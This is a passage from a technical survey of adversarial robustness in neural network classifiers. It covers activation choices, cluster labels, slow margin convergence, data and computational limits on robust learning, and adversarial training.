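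They also tried an ordinary cubic ReLU, $\sigma(w_j^\top x)^3$, without the division by $\|w_j\|^2$. Rescaling the outgoing weights turns either kind of network into the other, so both can represent the same functions. Yet gradient descent on the ordinary cubic network didn't find robust weights.

The size of the weights may explain this result. On the hundred points with the ordinary cubic activation, the averaging network again has a smaller squared weight norm than the robust network, by a factor of about 2.7. The robust function is the same as before, but expressing it now takes larger weights relative to the averaging function. This comparison fits the experiment but doesn't prove where training ends.

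The result counts against the view that gradient descent plays no part in making networks non-robust. Both cases have the same data, labels and available functions, and a robust network exists in both. They differ only in how the weights encode the function, which matters because gradient descent operates on the weights. It is more accurate to say that gradient descent finds robust networks when small weights and robustness happen to coincide.

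Large initial weights also prevented the pReLU network from becoming robust. This agrees with the earlier results on leftover random weights, since these clusters lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Small initial weights allow averaging in a ReLU network, but not in a pReLU network on these data. With a suitable activation, small initial weights can therefore avoid both leftover random weights and averaging.

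### pReLU networks on images

Min and Vidal (2024) tested pReLU on real data, starting with a two-layer network of 500 neurons trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They used the Adam optimiser and initial weights of ordinary size. As $p$ increased, the networks became more robust to bounded changes to each pixel, and accuracy on clean images also rose slightly.

The neurons did not each specialise in one digit, which is how the theory would have explained this. Min and Vidal found that the hidden layer's responses to the training images varied in more independent directions when $p$ was larger, and they conjecture that this made the networks more robust. Networks trained to recognise all ten digits also became more robust with pReLU, although that task doesn't merge several digits under one label. So pReLU seems to improve robustness on MNIST, but perhaps not for the reason the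 theorem gives.

In another test, Min and Vidal used a dataset of 256 object classes, which they merged arbitrarily into ten groups. They kept the layers of a ResNet-152 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new pReLU network on its internal representations. These representations cluster by class, so they resemble the data assumed in the theory more closely than raw pixels do. Higher values of $p$ again improved both accuracy and robustness. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of structure to obtain robustness guarantees.

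pReLU networks also have practical drawbacks. A neuron's output grows with the $p$-th power of the input's length, so the inputs need to have similar lengths for training to be stable. If $p$ is too large, nearly every response is close to zero, and so is the gradient. These experiments trained only two-layer networks or the last layers of a larger one, and do not test whether a deep network with pReLU throughout would become robust to changes in pixels.

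### Labels for the clusters

Gradient descent can also find a robust network with the ordinary ReLU if the labels identify the clusters. Li, Pan and colleagues proved this under the same data assumptions as their averaging theorem. They train a network to predict the cluster, with one output for each of the $k$ clusters and a separate small group of neurons for each output. To get the two-class answer, they convert the outputs to probabilities, add up those of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones.

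After enough steps, the weight vector of every neuron in group $j$ is close to a multiple of the single centre $\mu_j$. If the centres have length $\sqrt d$, the network's two-class answer withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, compared with $\sqrt{d/k}$ when training uses only two labels.

This happens because the clusters in a class no longer share an output. With two labels, examples from every positive cluster push the same output up. With cluster labels, an example from cluster 2 pushes down the output for cluster 1, so training suppresses any response to cluster 2 in the neurons for cluster 1. The network also doesn't need biases to filter out weak responses, because the exponentials used to convert outputs to probabilities let the largest output dominate the smaller ones.

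More detailed labels don't make every accurate network robust, however. Li, Pan and colleagues constructed a network that predicts every cluster correctly but is still fragile. Its neuron for cluster $j$ has the weight vector

$$\mu_j+\sum_{l\in J}\mu_l,$$

where $J$ contains all the clusters in the same class as $j$. At its own centre, the neuron responds twice as strongly as at the other centres in its class, so the right output always wins. But every neuron still contains the class average, and an attacker can exploit it with a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

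With cluster labels and five clusters per class, this fragile network's weight vectors are about 2.8 times as long as those of a robust network with the same lead for the correct output. Li, Pan and colleagues conclude that the labels help only in combination with the implicit bias of gradient descent, which leads to a fragile network when there are two labels and a robust one when there are $k$.

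In their experiments, networks trained on cluster labels did learn separate centres, both on artificial data and in the last layers of a CIFAR-10 network. But this remedy needs someone to know the clusters and label them. The proof also requires at least order $k^8/\eta$ training steps, whereas the averaging result requires only order $1/\eta$.

For natural images, class labels are not detailed enough. The standard network that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 learned all ten classes separately and still had 0% accuracy under attack. A class such as "dog" may contain many clusters that the labels don't distinguish. More detailed labels may help, since Li, Pan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which labeling the parts of objects substantially improved robustness.

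### A robust limit that training approaches slowly

The two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues shows in detail why gradient descent can be so slow to reach a robust limit. For a single number $x$ as input, the network computes

$$f(x)=\sigma(w_1x+b_1)-\sigma(w_2x+b_2).$$

Its two training points are $1$, with label $+1$, and $-1$, with label $-1$, so the best possible input margin is 1. The outgoing weights are fixed, and gradient descent trains the other four parameters to minimise the average exponential loss.

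Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that once the average loss is below 0.5, gradient flow converges in direction to

$$(w_1,b_1,w_2,b_2)\ \propto\ (0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5,\ 0.5).$$

This network computes $f(x)=x$, up to scale, between the two points, so its input margin is exactly 1. Gradient descent with a fixed step size provably has the same limit.

During training, each neuron eventually becomes inactive on the point with the opposite label. From then on, neuron 1 depends only on the point $1$ and neuron 2 only on the point $-1$, and the updates are

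$$w_1\leftarrow w_1+\tfrac\eta2e^{-(w_1+b_1)},\qquad b_1\leftarrow b_1+\tfrac\eta2e^{-(w_1+b_1)},$$

$$w_2\leftarrow w_2-\tfrac\eta2e^{w_2-b_2},\qquad b_2\leftarrow b_2+\tfrac\eta2e^{w_2-b_2}.$$

Each neuron's weight and bias change by the same amount, so $w_1-b_1$ and $w_2+b_2$ never change again. The decision boundary is at

$$x^\star=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

As training continues, the numerator approaches half of the constant $(w_1-b_1)+(w_2+b_2)$. Unless this constant is zero, the boundary approaches 0 only because the denominator grows. But the updates shrink exponentially as the weights grow, so the denominator grows only like $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. This limits the input margin to the $1/\ln t$ rate.

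Researchers already knew this rate for linear classifiers, where it follows from the slow growth of the weights. The non-linear case needed a separate proof because the biases could have moved the boundary quickly even if the weights grew slowly.

### What the rate means in practice

Suppose training uses a step size of 0.1 and starts with $w_1=2.8$, $w_2=-0.3$ and zero biases. The boundary starts at 0, so the network is initially as robust as possible. But the point $-1$ has a much smaller margin, so neuron 2 changes faster than neuron 1 and the boundary moves away from 0. It reaches 0.20 after about 300 steps and then starts to return. It is at 0.15 after 10,000 steps, 0.096 after a million and 0.047 after a trillion. Getting within 0.01 of 0 would take more than $10^{54}$ steps.

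Smorodinsky and colleagues also proved a bound that applies after a modest number of steps. For a step size of at most 0.3, zero initial biases, $w_1$ between 2.7 and 3, and $w_2$ between $-0.5$ and 0, it says that

$$x^\star(t)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{25+5\ln(1+4\eta t)}\qquad\text{for all } t\ge 7/\eta.$$

In the example above, this guarantees a gap of at least 0.011 after a million steps, while the actual gap is over eight times larger. A common random initialisation satisfies the conditions on the weights with a fixed probability of only about 1 in 650.

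Their simulations covered this initialisation more broadly. Of 10,000 runs, 2,368 reached a small loss, and the others started with a weight of the wrong sign. In about 10% of the successful runs, the numerator of $x^\star$ settled at 1 or more, so the denominator must reach at least 100 to bring the gap down to 0.01. Since the denominator grows like $\ln t$, reaching 100 takes roughly $10^{43}$ steps.

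Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and argue that larger networks are unlikely to avoid the problem. But the network in the example is never very fragile, because its input margin is always at least about 0.8 out of a possible 1. Only the last part of the improvement takes an enormous number of steps. In half of the successful runs, the numerator settles below about 0.38, so the typical gap after a million steps is at most about 0.03. A gap this small can't explain why image classifiers fail under perturbations far smaller than the separation between classes.

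The size of the shortfall also depends heavily on the initial weights. If both weights in the example start at a hundredth of their previous values, the boundary is within 0.005 of the best position after 100 steps. The shortfall still shrinks at the rate $1/\ln t$, but the constant factor is tiny.

The slow rate matters more when what remains of the initial weights is large compared with what training has learned, which can happen when the inputs have many unused dimensions. Depth may make this worse. Lyu and Li proved that in a homogeneous network of order $L$, the norm of the weights grows only as $(\ln t)^{1/L}$. For $L=4$, going from a thousand steps to a million raises the norm by only about 19%, ignoring constants. Any component of the initial weights that training never changes would therefore shrink only slowly relative to the weights as a whole.

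### Faster methods

Plain gradient descent is slow because the gradient of the exponential loss shrinks along with the loss. Normalised gradient descent compensates by dividing each step by the current loss:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)}{\mathcal L(\theta_t)}.$$

The steps then stay roughly constant in size, and the weights grow in proportion to $t$ instead of $\ln t$.

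For linear classifiers, the improvement is very large. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) summarises the known rates for $n$ examples and $T$ steps. The last column of the table gives the number of steps needed to bring the gap to 0.01 with 1,000 examples, ignoring constants.

| Method | Gap to the maximum margin | Steps for a gap of 0.01 |
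|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, early analyses | $\ln n/\ln T$ | about $10^{300}$ |
| Steps divided by the loss | $\ln n/T$ | about 700 |
| The same with momentum | $\ln n/T^2$ | about 26 |

With momentum, each step also includes a share of the previous ones. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, the algorithm in *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) is faster still. It repeatedly scales up the weights instead of waiting for them to grow, and its gap shrinks exponentially in the number of steps.

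Dividing by the loss would also work in the two-neuron network once each neuron responds only to its own point. The outputs at the two training points are then linear in the parameters, and larger steps in the same direction can't switch a neuron off at its own point. In the example where ordinary gradient descent needed more than $10^{54}$ steps, the normalised method would bring the boundary within 0.01 of the best position in about 1,200 steps.

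However, the proofs for linear classifiers do not generally carry over to networks. Wang, Hu and colleagues obtain their rates by rewriting training as a game between a player who picks the weights and a player who picks how much each example counts. Their argument requires the margins to be linear in the weights, and they are not in a ReLU network whose neurons switch on and off during training. Smorodinsky and colleagues point out a more practical danger, that too large a step can leave a neuron inactive on every example. Its gradient is then zero, so it may never recover.

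A faster method may also have a different limit from gradient descent. Two results offer some reassurance for smooth homogeneous networks. Lyu and Li's theorem allows step sizes that grow almost in inverse proportion to the loss, and still guarantees that every limiting direction is that of a KKT point. Gronich and Vardi proved convergence to KKT points for normalised steepest descent, a family of methods that includes normalised gradient descent and versions for norms other than the Euclidean one. Neither result gives a rate for the input margin or covers ReLU networks. Even for a large fixed step size, *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks* (2024) had to correct for the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow to prove that the margin converges.

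Experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In Lyu and Li's MNIST runs with growing step sizes, training remained stable and the loss dropped below $10^{-800}$. The networks were also noticeably more robust to Euclidean perturbations on both training and test images.

Methods that converge faster can help only if the network they converge to is robust. For a ReLU network trained on nearly orthogonal data with two labels, every KKT point is fragile, so faster convergence makes the network fragile earlier in training.

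## Too little data or too little computation

A better optimiser can't help if the training set contains too little information to identify a robust classifier, or if no fast algorithm can find one from that data. These limits mostly affect robustness on new inputs. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network robust on most training images but on fewer than half of the test images. A shortage of data or computation might explain that gap.

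### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two classes centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$. An example with label $y$ is $y\theta$ plus Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate is of order $d^{1/4}$. The attacker can change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. A natural classifier takes the sign of $w^\top x$, where

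$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i.$$

Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma=5$. With a single training example, the noise in each coordinate of $w$ is five times as large as the signal, but the signal adds up across coordinates while the noise mostly cancels. On new inputs, $y\,w^\top x$ averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is wrong on roughly 1 input in 20,000.

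An attacker can keep the noise in $w$ from canceling by changing every coordinate of the input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction, which lowers $y\,w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$. With one training example, $\sum_j|w_j|$ is about 40,700, mostly because of noise, and an attacker with $\varepsilon=0.5$ can fool the classifier on almost every input. With 25 examples, the sum falls to about 11,700. The same attack then lowers the average of $y\,w^\top x$ from 10,000 to about 4,200, which is still six standard deviations above zero.

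Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, and that order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy when $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. With fewer than order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly one half, about the same as a classifier that ignores its input.

The proof of the lower bound draws $\theta$ at random from a Gaussian and lets the attacker compute the best estimate of $\theta$ from the training set. The attacker subtracts this estimate from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can distinguish them. The attack is allowed only if no coordinate of the estimate exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. For $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and one training example,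 the largest coordinate is about 0.8. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that a better method could learn a classifier robust to $\varepsilon=0.5$ from one example in this case.

The same perturbation works on many inputs and against every learning algorithm. Averaging over clusters also produces perturbations that transfer between networks, so the fact that real adversarial examples transfer doesn't favour either explanation.

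### Thresholds and unlabelled examples

The amount of data needed can also depend on the type of classifier. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with a hidden class pattern slightly more often than not. As in the first model, one example is enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers need about $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand even quite small perturbations. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ needs only one example to be robust, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1.

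MNIST images are nearly black and white, so they resemble this second model. Adding a fixed thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images it needed to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

In the Gaussian model, most of the extra examples don't need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) train a classifier on a few labelled examples, use it to label many more, and average them all. Many of these labels are wrong, but the average still points close to $\theta$ because the right labels outnumber the wrong ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves a similar result with a single labelled example.

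Carmon and colleagues then added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. A method that combines these images with TRADES reached 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for TRADES on the original data. Standard training with the added images gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. The extra data therefore helped only when the training objective rewarded robustness.

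More data can also widen the gap by which robust classifiers do worse than standard ones on clean inputs. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) measures this gap as the difference in loss between robust and standard linear classifiers. For Gaussian data with a fairly weak attacker, the gap first grows with the number of examples and later shrinks. With the values used above and $\varepsilon=0.5$, it keeps growing up to at least 37 examples.

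### A robust rule that no algorithm can learn

The Gaussian model requires about $\sqrt d$ times as much data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs tasks for which the required amount is exponential in $d$. The first $d-1$ coordinates of an input are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, so they specify a corner of a hypercube. An arbitrary function $\varphi$ assigns a label to every corner. The last coordinate is $\delta\varphi(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1})$, where $\delta$ is tiny, so its sign also gives the label. Li and colleagues used a similar small coordinate to prove that robust networks can need exponential size.

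For a training set of $n$ examples, Prach and Lampert set $d=\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+7$ and consider all possible functions $\varphi$. They proved three things:

- For every $\varphi$, some classifier has perfect accuracy under all perturbations shorter than 1.
- A linear classifier that uses only the last coordinate has perfect clean accuracy.
- Every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%, where the average is over all functions $\varphi$ and all training sets.

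The perfect robust classifier rounds the first $d-1$ coordinates to the nearest corner and looks up $\varphi$ there. A perturbation shorter than 1 can't change the sign of any of these coordinates, so it can't change the corner.

For the third result, the attacker sets the last coordinate to zero, which takes a perturbation of length only $\delta$. The learner must then get the label from the corner. If that corner did not appear in the training set, its label is independent of everything the learner has seen, and any answer is right half the time. A training set of $n$ examples covers at most $n$ of the $2^{d-1}$ corners, so the average robust accuracy is at most

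$$\frac12+\frac{n}{2^d}.$$

With 50,000 examples, as in CIFAR-10, the construction needs only 23 dimensions. The hypercube then has about 4.2 million corners, the training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and the average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

This result depends on averaging over all functions. Almost every $\varphi$ is a table with no pattern, but if $\varphi$ were the first coordinate, an algorithm that tries simple rules first would find it from a handful of examples. The theorem applies to images only to the extent that their large, robust features determine the label in a similarly patternless way. People recognise unfamiliar pictures of cats from such features, which suggests that there is a pattern to learn.

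A theorem by Bubeck and colleagues bounds the number of examples needed when the classifier is chosen from a restricted list $\mathcal F$. If the list contains a robust classifier for every task in a family, choosing the one with the lowest robust error on the training set reaches a fixed target error with order $\log|\mathcal F|$ examples. The hypercube tasks need a list of $2^{2^{d-1}}$ classifiers. The logarithm of the list's size is still exponential in $d$, so the two theorems are consistent.

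If a neural network with $m$ weights and $\ell$ layers can approximately generate the inputs of each class, then on the order of $m\ell$ examples are enough to learn a robust classifier, up to logarithmic factors. Bubeck and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that robustness takes too much data. But for a generator with a million weights and ten layers, the bound is about ten million examples, which is 200 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

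### Data and robustness on CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert looked for signs of a data shortage on real images. They mostly used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. For these networks they report certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which the network's outputs guarantee a correct answer under every perturbation with Euclidean norm up to $36/255$, or about 0.14.

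Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images by about 5 percentage points. Total computation stayed fixed because training used more passes on smaller sets. Increasing the computation with a fixed training set helped much less, and the gains flattened out. This suggests that longer training with the same algorithm won't close the gap, but a different algorithm might still achieve higher certified accuracy with the same images.

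Network capacity was not the limit at this amount of data. After 3,000 passes over the training data without augmentation, one network had certified answers for nearly all training images, even at a perturbation length of 1, but did much worse on test images.

They also tested whether CIFAR-10 contains anything like the faint coordinate. They split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained networks on selected components.

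| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean test accuracy of a standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | about 43% |
| All but the first 512 | about 2% | about 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | about 39% |

So directions with little variance are very useful for ordinary classification. When Prach and Lampert kept only the first 16 components and those after the 512th, a standard network reached 86% clean accuracy. Certified accuracy was only 35%, compared with 62% on whole images. As in the hypercube, the strong features in this reduced dataset generalise poorly and the weak ones are hard to use robustly.

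The comparison is imperfect because an attacker can erase the hypercube's last coordinate completely, but a perturbation of length 0.14 can't remove the part of an image beyond the first 512 components. That part typically has length 2 if pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, though the differences between classes within it may be much smaller. The comparison is closer for the last 1,024 components, whose typical length is only about 0.2.

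In a final experiment, they trained the same architecture with two settings of its loss function. One gave 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy, and the other gave 76.8% and 61.7%. Together with the results of Carmon and colleagues, this suggests that the training objective accounts for much of the difference between a standard network and today's robust ones, although a certified accuracy of zero doesn't prove that attacks would succeed. A shortage of data better explains the errors that remain after robust training.

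### Learning a robust classifier from outside the class

Even unlimited data may not help if the algorithm can return only certain classifiers. Learning theorists call an algorithm proper if it always returns a member of the class of classifiers it is trying to match. Training a fixed architecture is proper because it always produces a network of that architecture. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that no proper algorithm can robustly learn certain very simple classes.

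The argument starts with $3m$ inputs, all with label $+1$, so far apart that an attacker can't move any two of them to the same point. Each classifier in the class outputs $+1$ everywhere except at $m$ isolated points, its flaws. The attacker can reach each of a classifier's flaws from a different input, and no two classifiers share a flaw.

Suppose the data come only from the $2m$ inputs around which one classifier has no flaws. After $m$ training examples, a proper algorithm can avoid every classifier with a flaw near an example it has seen. But the classifier it chooses must have $m$ flaws near the remaining inputs, and the algorithm can't determine which of those inputs will occur. On average, the attacker can fool the chosen classifier on at least a quarter of the inputs that occur.

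An improper algorithm can solve this problem by taking a majority vote of any three classifiers. At most one of them is wrong at any point, so the vote is always right, although the vote itself is not in the class. By combining such constructions for every $m$, Montasser and colleagues obtained a class that no proper algorithm can learn robustly from any fixed number of examples. Yet the class is simple. Its VC dimension is at most 1, which means that no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels from it.

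They also proved that a majority vote over classifiers that are each robust on a small part of the training set can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension. Their bound on the number of examples can be exponential in the VC dimension, though for linear classifiers it grows only roughly as the square of the dimension.

If a class of networks behaved like this example, adversarial training with any optimiser could produce a network that is robust on every training example but still fails on new inputs. But a vote of three networks is a larger network, so a wider architecture could remove the obstacle. The classifiers in the example also have isolated flaws that no two of them share, whereas trained networks often make the same mistakes on the same adversarial examples.

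### Statistical queries

Learning a robust classifier can also require few examples but exponential time. The main theorem of Bubeck and colleagues gives evidence of this in the statistical query model. In this model, the learner submits a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives its average over each class, with an error of up to $\tau$, rather than seeing individual examples. A learner that makes $T$ queries can be run on roughly $T/\tau^2$ real examples.

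The construction hides the difference between the classes from such averages. Consider two distributions over single numbers:

- Distribution $A$ takes the values $-1$ and $1$, each with probability $\tfrac12$.
- Distribution $B$ takes the value $0$ with probability $\tfrac23$ and the values $\pm\sqrt3$ with probability $\tfrac16$ each.

$A$ and $B$ both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard Gaussian. They first differ in the fourth moment, the average of the fourth power, which is 1 for $A$ and 3 for $B$. But every value of $A$ is at least 0.73 away from every value of $B$, so a single sample is enough to identify which distribution it came from.

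Bubeck and colleagues use longer lists of values, whose first $m$ moments match the Gaussian's, and blur them slightly. They choose $k$ hidden perpendicular directions in $d$ dimensions. Inputs from one class follow $A$ along every hidden direction, inputs from the other class follow $B$, and both classes are Gaussian in all other directions. Anyone who knows the hidden directions can classify robustly, because an attacker has to change the input along many of them at once, moving it a distance of order $\sqrt{k/m}$.

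Finding the hidden directions is the hard part, because both classes look almost exactly Gaussian along a typical direction. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular places to hide the directions, and each query is informative about only a tiny share of them. Finally, an extra coordinate equals 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other. A linear classifier can easily learn from this coordinate, but an attacker with a perturbation longer than $\rho$ can erase the difference.

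For this task, on the order of $d$ examples are enough to learn a classifier that withstands perturbations of any chosen constant length. But a learner that uses statistical queries needs exponentially many queries to withstand perturbations only slightly longer than $\rho$, even if the error $\tau$ is exponentially small. The guaranteed robustness is modest, since perturbations of constant length are small compared with the inputs, which have length about $\sqrt d$.

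### What the query bound means for gradient descent

The theorem is relevant to gradient descent because a gradient is an average over training examples, and each of its coordinates resembles the answer to a statistical query. This is also true in adversarial training, because the perturbed version of an example depends only on that example and the current weights. If the resemblance is close enough, no architecture, initialisation or learning rate will let gradient descent solve this task efficiently.

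How closely gradient descent matches statistical query learning depends on the precision of the gradients and the number of examples used per step. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) analyses training that rounds each coordinate of the gradient to a multiple of $r$ and uses $b$ new examples per step. If $b$ is much larger than $\log(d)/r^2$, gradient descent can learn only what statistical query algorithms can. If $b$ is below $1/(8r)$, gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples.

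For $d=3{,}072$ and $r=1/256$, these thresholds are about 530,000 and 32. Many ordinary batch sizes lie between them, where neither result applies. Finer rounding would put these batch sizes in the second range, but the proof for that range uses networks designed so that gradient steps carry out another algorithm, and ordinary image classifiers aren't designed that way. The query bound is therefore good evidence that ordinary gradient descent would fail on the hidden-direction task, though it doesn't prove this for every form of gradient descent.

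### Hardness for every fast algorithm

An algorithm that examines individual inputs can sometimes succeed where averages give little information. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) gives a fast algorithm that can find a hidden direction from $2d$ examples when the values along it come from a short known list. Matching many moments of a Gaussian is therefore not enough to make a task hard. But the algorithm works only when any blur in those values is exponentially small in $d$. The blur in the construction of Bubeck and colleagues is much larger, about $1/m$, so the algorithm doesn't appear to solve their task.

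Hardness results based on cryptography apply to all polynomial-time algorithms. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which one class consists of random bit strings and the other of strings from a generator with a secret key. The key makes it possible to tell the classes apart, but doing so in polynomial time without it would violate a standard cryptographic assumption. An extra coordinate again reveals the label to a learner that doesn't need to be robust.

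In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan pointed out that the known fast classifier for this task tolerates only a constant number of changed bits, even with the key. They fixed this with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a receiver can recover a damaged message. In their version, a fast classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits, but no fast algorithm can learn any useful robust classifier. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

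All these tasks are artificial, and Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their explanation is whether natural data is hard in the same way. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) finds that efficient robust learning can be hard even in simple settings, and suggests that requiring correct answers throughout a ball around each input may be too strict. Its examples include rules that check whether all the features on a list are present, which are much simpler than the rules for recognising objects.

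Degwekar and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that image classification is hard in this way. They proved that if a task has a fast robust classifier but no fast algorithm can learn one, the task yields a one-way function. A task with some further properties would even yield a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if pictures of everyday objects were a source of cryptography, and they suggest that researchers may simply not have found the right learning algorithm. However, their argument doesn't apply if robust image classification is hard only because different learners fail against different attackers, since their definition of hardness requires a single fast attacker that defeats every fast learner.

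## What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training measures the loss at perturbed examples, where a fragile network no longer does as well as a robust one. The network, the labels and the use of gradient descent stay the same, so comparing it with standard training shows how much of the fragility comes from the choice of loss.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

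$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the loss $L$ at the worst allowed perturbation of an input, and the outer minimization is over the weights, to make this loss low on average. If the objective is close to zero, the network's output stays correct under every allowed perturbation for almost all inputs.

Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so training alternates between two approximate steps:

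1. Start each training example at a random point within the allowed region, then take several steps of gradient ascent on the loss, changing the input while the weights stay fixed.
2. Take one gradient descent step on the weights, using the loss at the perturbed examples.

If the attacker can change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, one ascent step is

$$x'\leftarrow\Pi\big(x'+a\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x',y)\big),$$

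where $a$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns any coordinate that has moved too far to the nearest allowed value. Researchers call this attack projected gradient descent (PGD), because it descends on the negative of the loss.

The weight update treats the perturbations as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies treating them as fixed when each example has a single worst perturbation, because the gradient of the maximum loss then equals the gradient of the loss at that perturbation.

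PGD may miss the worst perturbation, though, because the loss usually has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations it found were far apart, but their losses were very similar. Much worse perturbations may still exist, but gradient-based attacks seem unlikely to find them. Networks trained against PGD kept over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks in their tests.

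### One data model, two training methods

Li and Li proved what standard and adversarial training each do on the same artificial images. An image consists of several patches. Each class $y$ has a robust feature $u_y$ and a non-robust feature $v_y$, which are different coordinate directions. A patch contains either $\alpha u_y$ or $\beta v_y$, plus noise. The attacker can change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, where

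$$\alpha\gg\varepsilon>\beta.$$

The attacker can erase a non-robust feature but only weaken a robust one. The non-robust features are weak but appear in many more patches, so the sum of $\beta^3$ over their patches is much larger than the sum of $\alpha^3$ over the robust patches. Li and Li compare the robust features to a cat's ears, which occupy only a few patches, and the non-robust features to faint textures across the rest of the picture.

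The network gives each class $i$ the score

$$F_i(X)=\sum_r\sum_p\phi(w_{i,r}^\top x_p)$$

and predicts the class with the highest score. The sums run over neurons $r$ and patches $p$. The activation $\phi$ is a smoothed ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs, cubic for small positive ones and linear for larger ones.

Both robust and fragile networks can bring the training loss close to zero. A fragile network can do so with weights for each class $i$ that are a large multiple of the non-robust feature $v_i$. An attacker can fool it by replacing $v_y$ with another class's non-robust feature in every patch that contains $v_y$. A network that instead uses a large multiple of the robust feature $u_i$ withstands every allowed perturbation on almost all new inputs.

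Li and Li proved that standard training from random weights produces a network that classifies all the training images and almost all new images correctly, but replacing the images' non-robust features almost always makes it misclassify them. This attack doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it also works on other networks trained the same way. Adversarial training produces a network that classifies all the training images and almost all new ones correctly under every allowed perturbation.

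Both theorems use the same architecture, and the numbers of examples and training steps are polynomial in the dimension. A lack of capacity, data or computation therefore can't explain the fragility in this model. Gradient descent can find the robust network, but with the standard loss it finds a fragile one.

### How the features grow

Each neuron's weight vector for class $i$ is roughly $Au_i+Bv_i$. Early in standard training, leaving out constants, the two coefficients change by

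$$A\leftarrow A+\eta s\,n_R\,\alpha^3A^2,\qquad B\leftarrow B+\eta s\,n_N\,\beta^3B^2,$$

where $n_R$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of robust and non-robust patches. The factor $s$ is the same for both and falls towards zero as the network fits the data.

Li and Li ran a simulation with one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. $A$ and $B$ then grow at rates $8A^2$ and $15B^2$. Suppose both coefficients start at 0.025, a typical value for the largest of 100 neurons under the simulation's random initialisation. When $B$ reaches 1, $A$ is only about 0.05. By then the network fits the data using the non-robust feature, and $s$ is too small for $A$ to catch up.

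If the cubic part of the activation were a fourth power instead, the corresponding numbers would be 16 and 15, and the robust feature would have a slight advantage. Li and Li's assumptions exclude this case, but the result is consistent with Min and Vidal's finding that a higher power can change which features gradient descent learns.

In Li and Li's version of adversarial training, the attack is a single gradient ascent step of size at most $\varepsilon$. Below that maximum, the step is proportional to the gradient of the network's score, so it is tiny while the weights are small. Early training is therefore almost the same as standard training, and the non-robust feature again grows faster.

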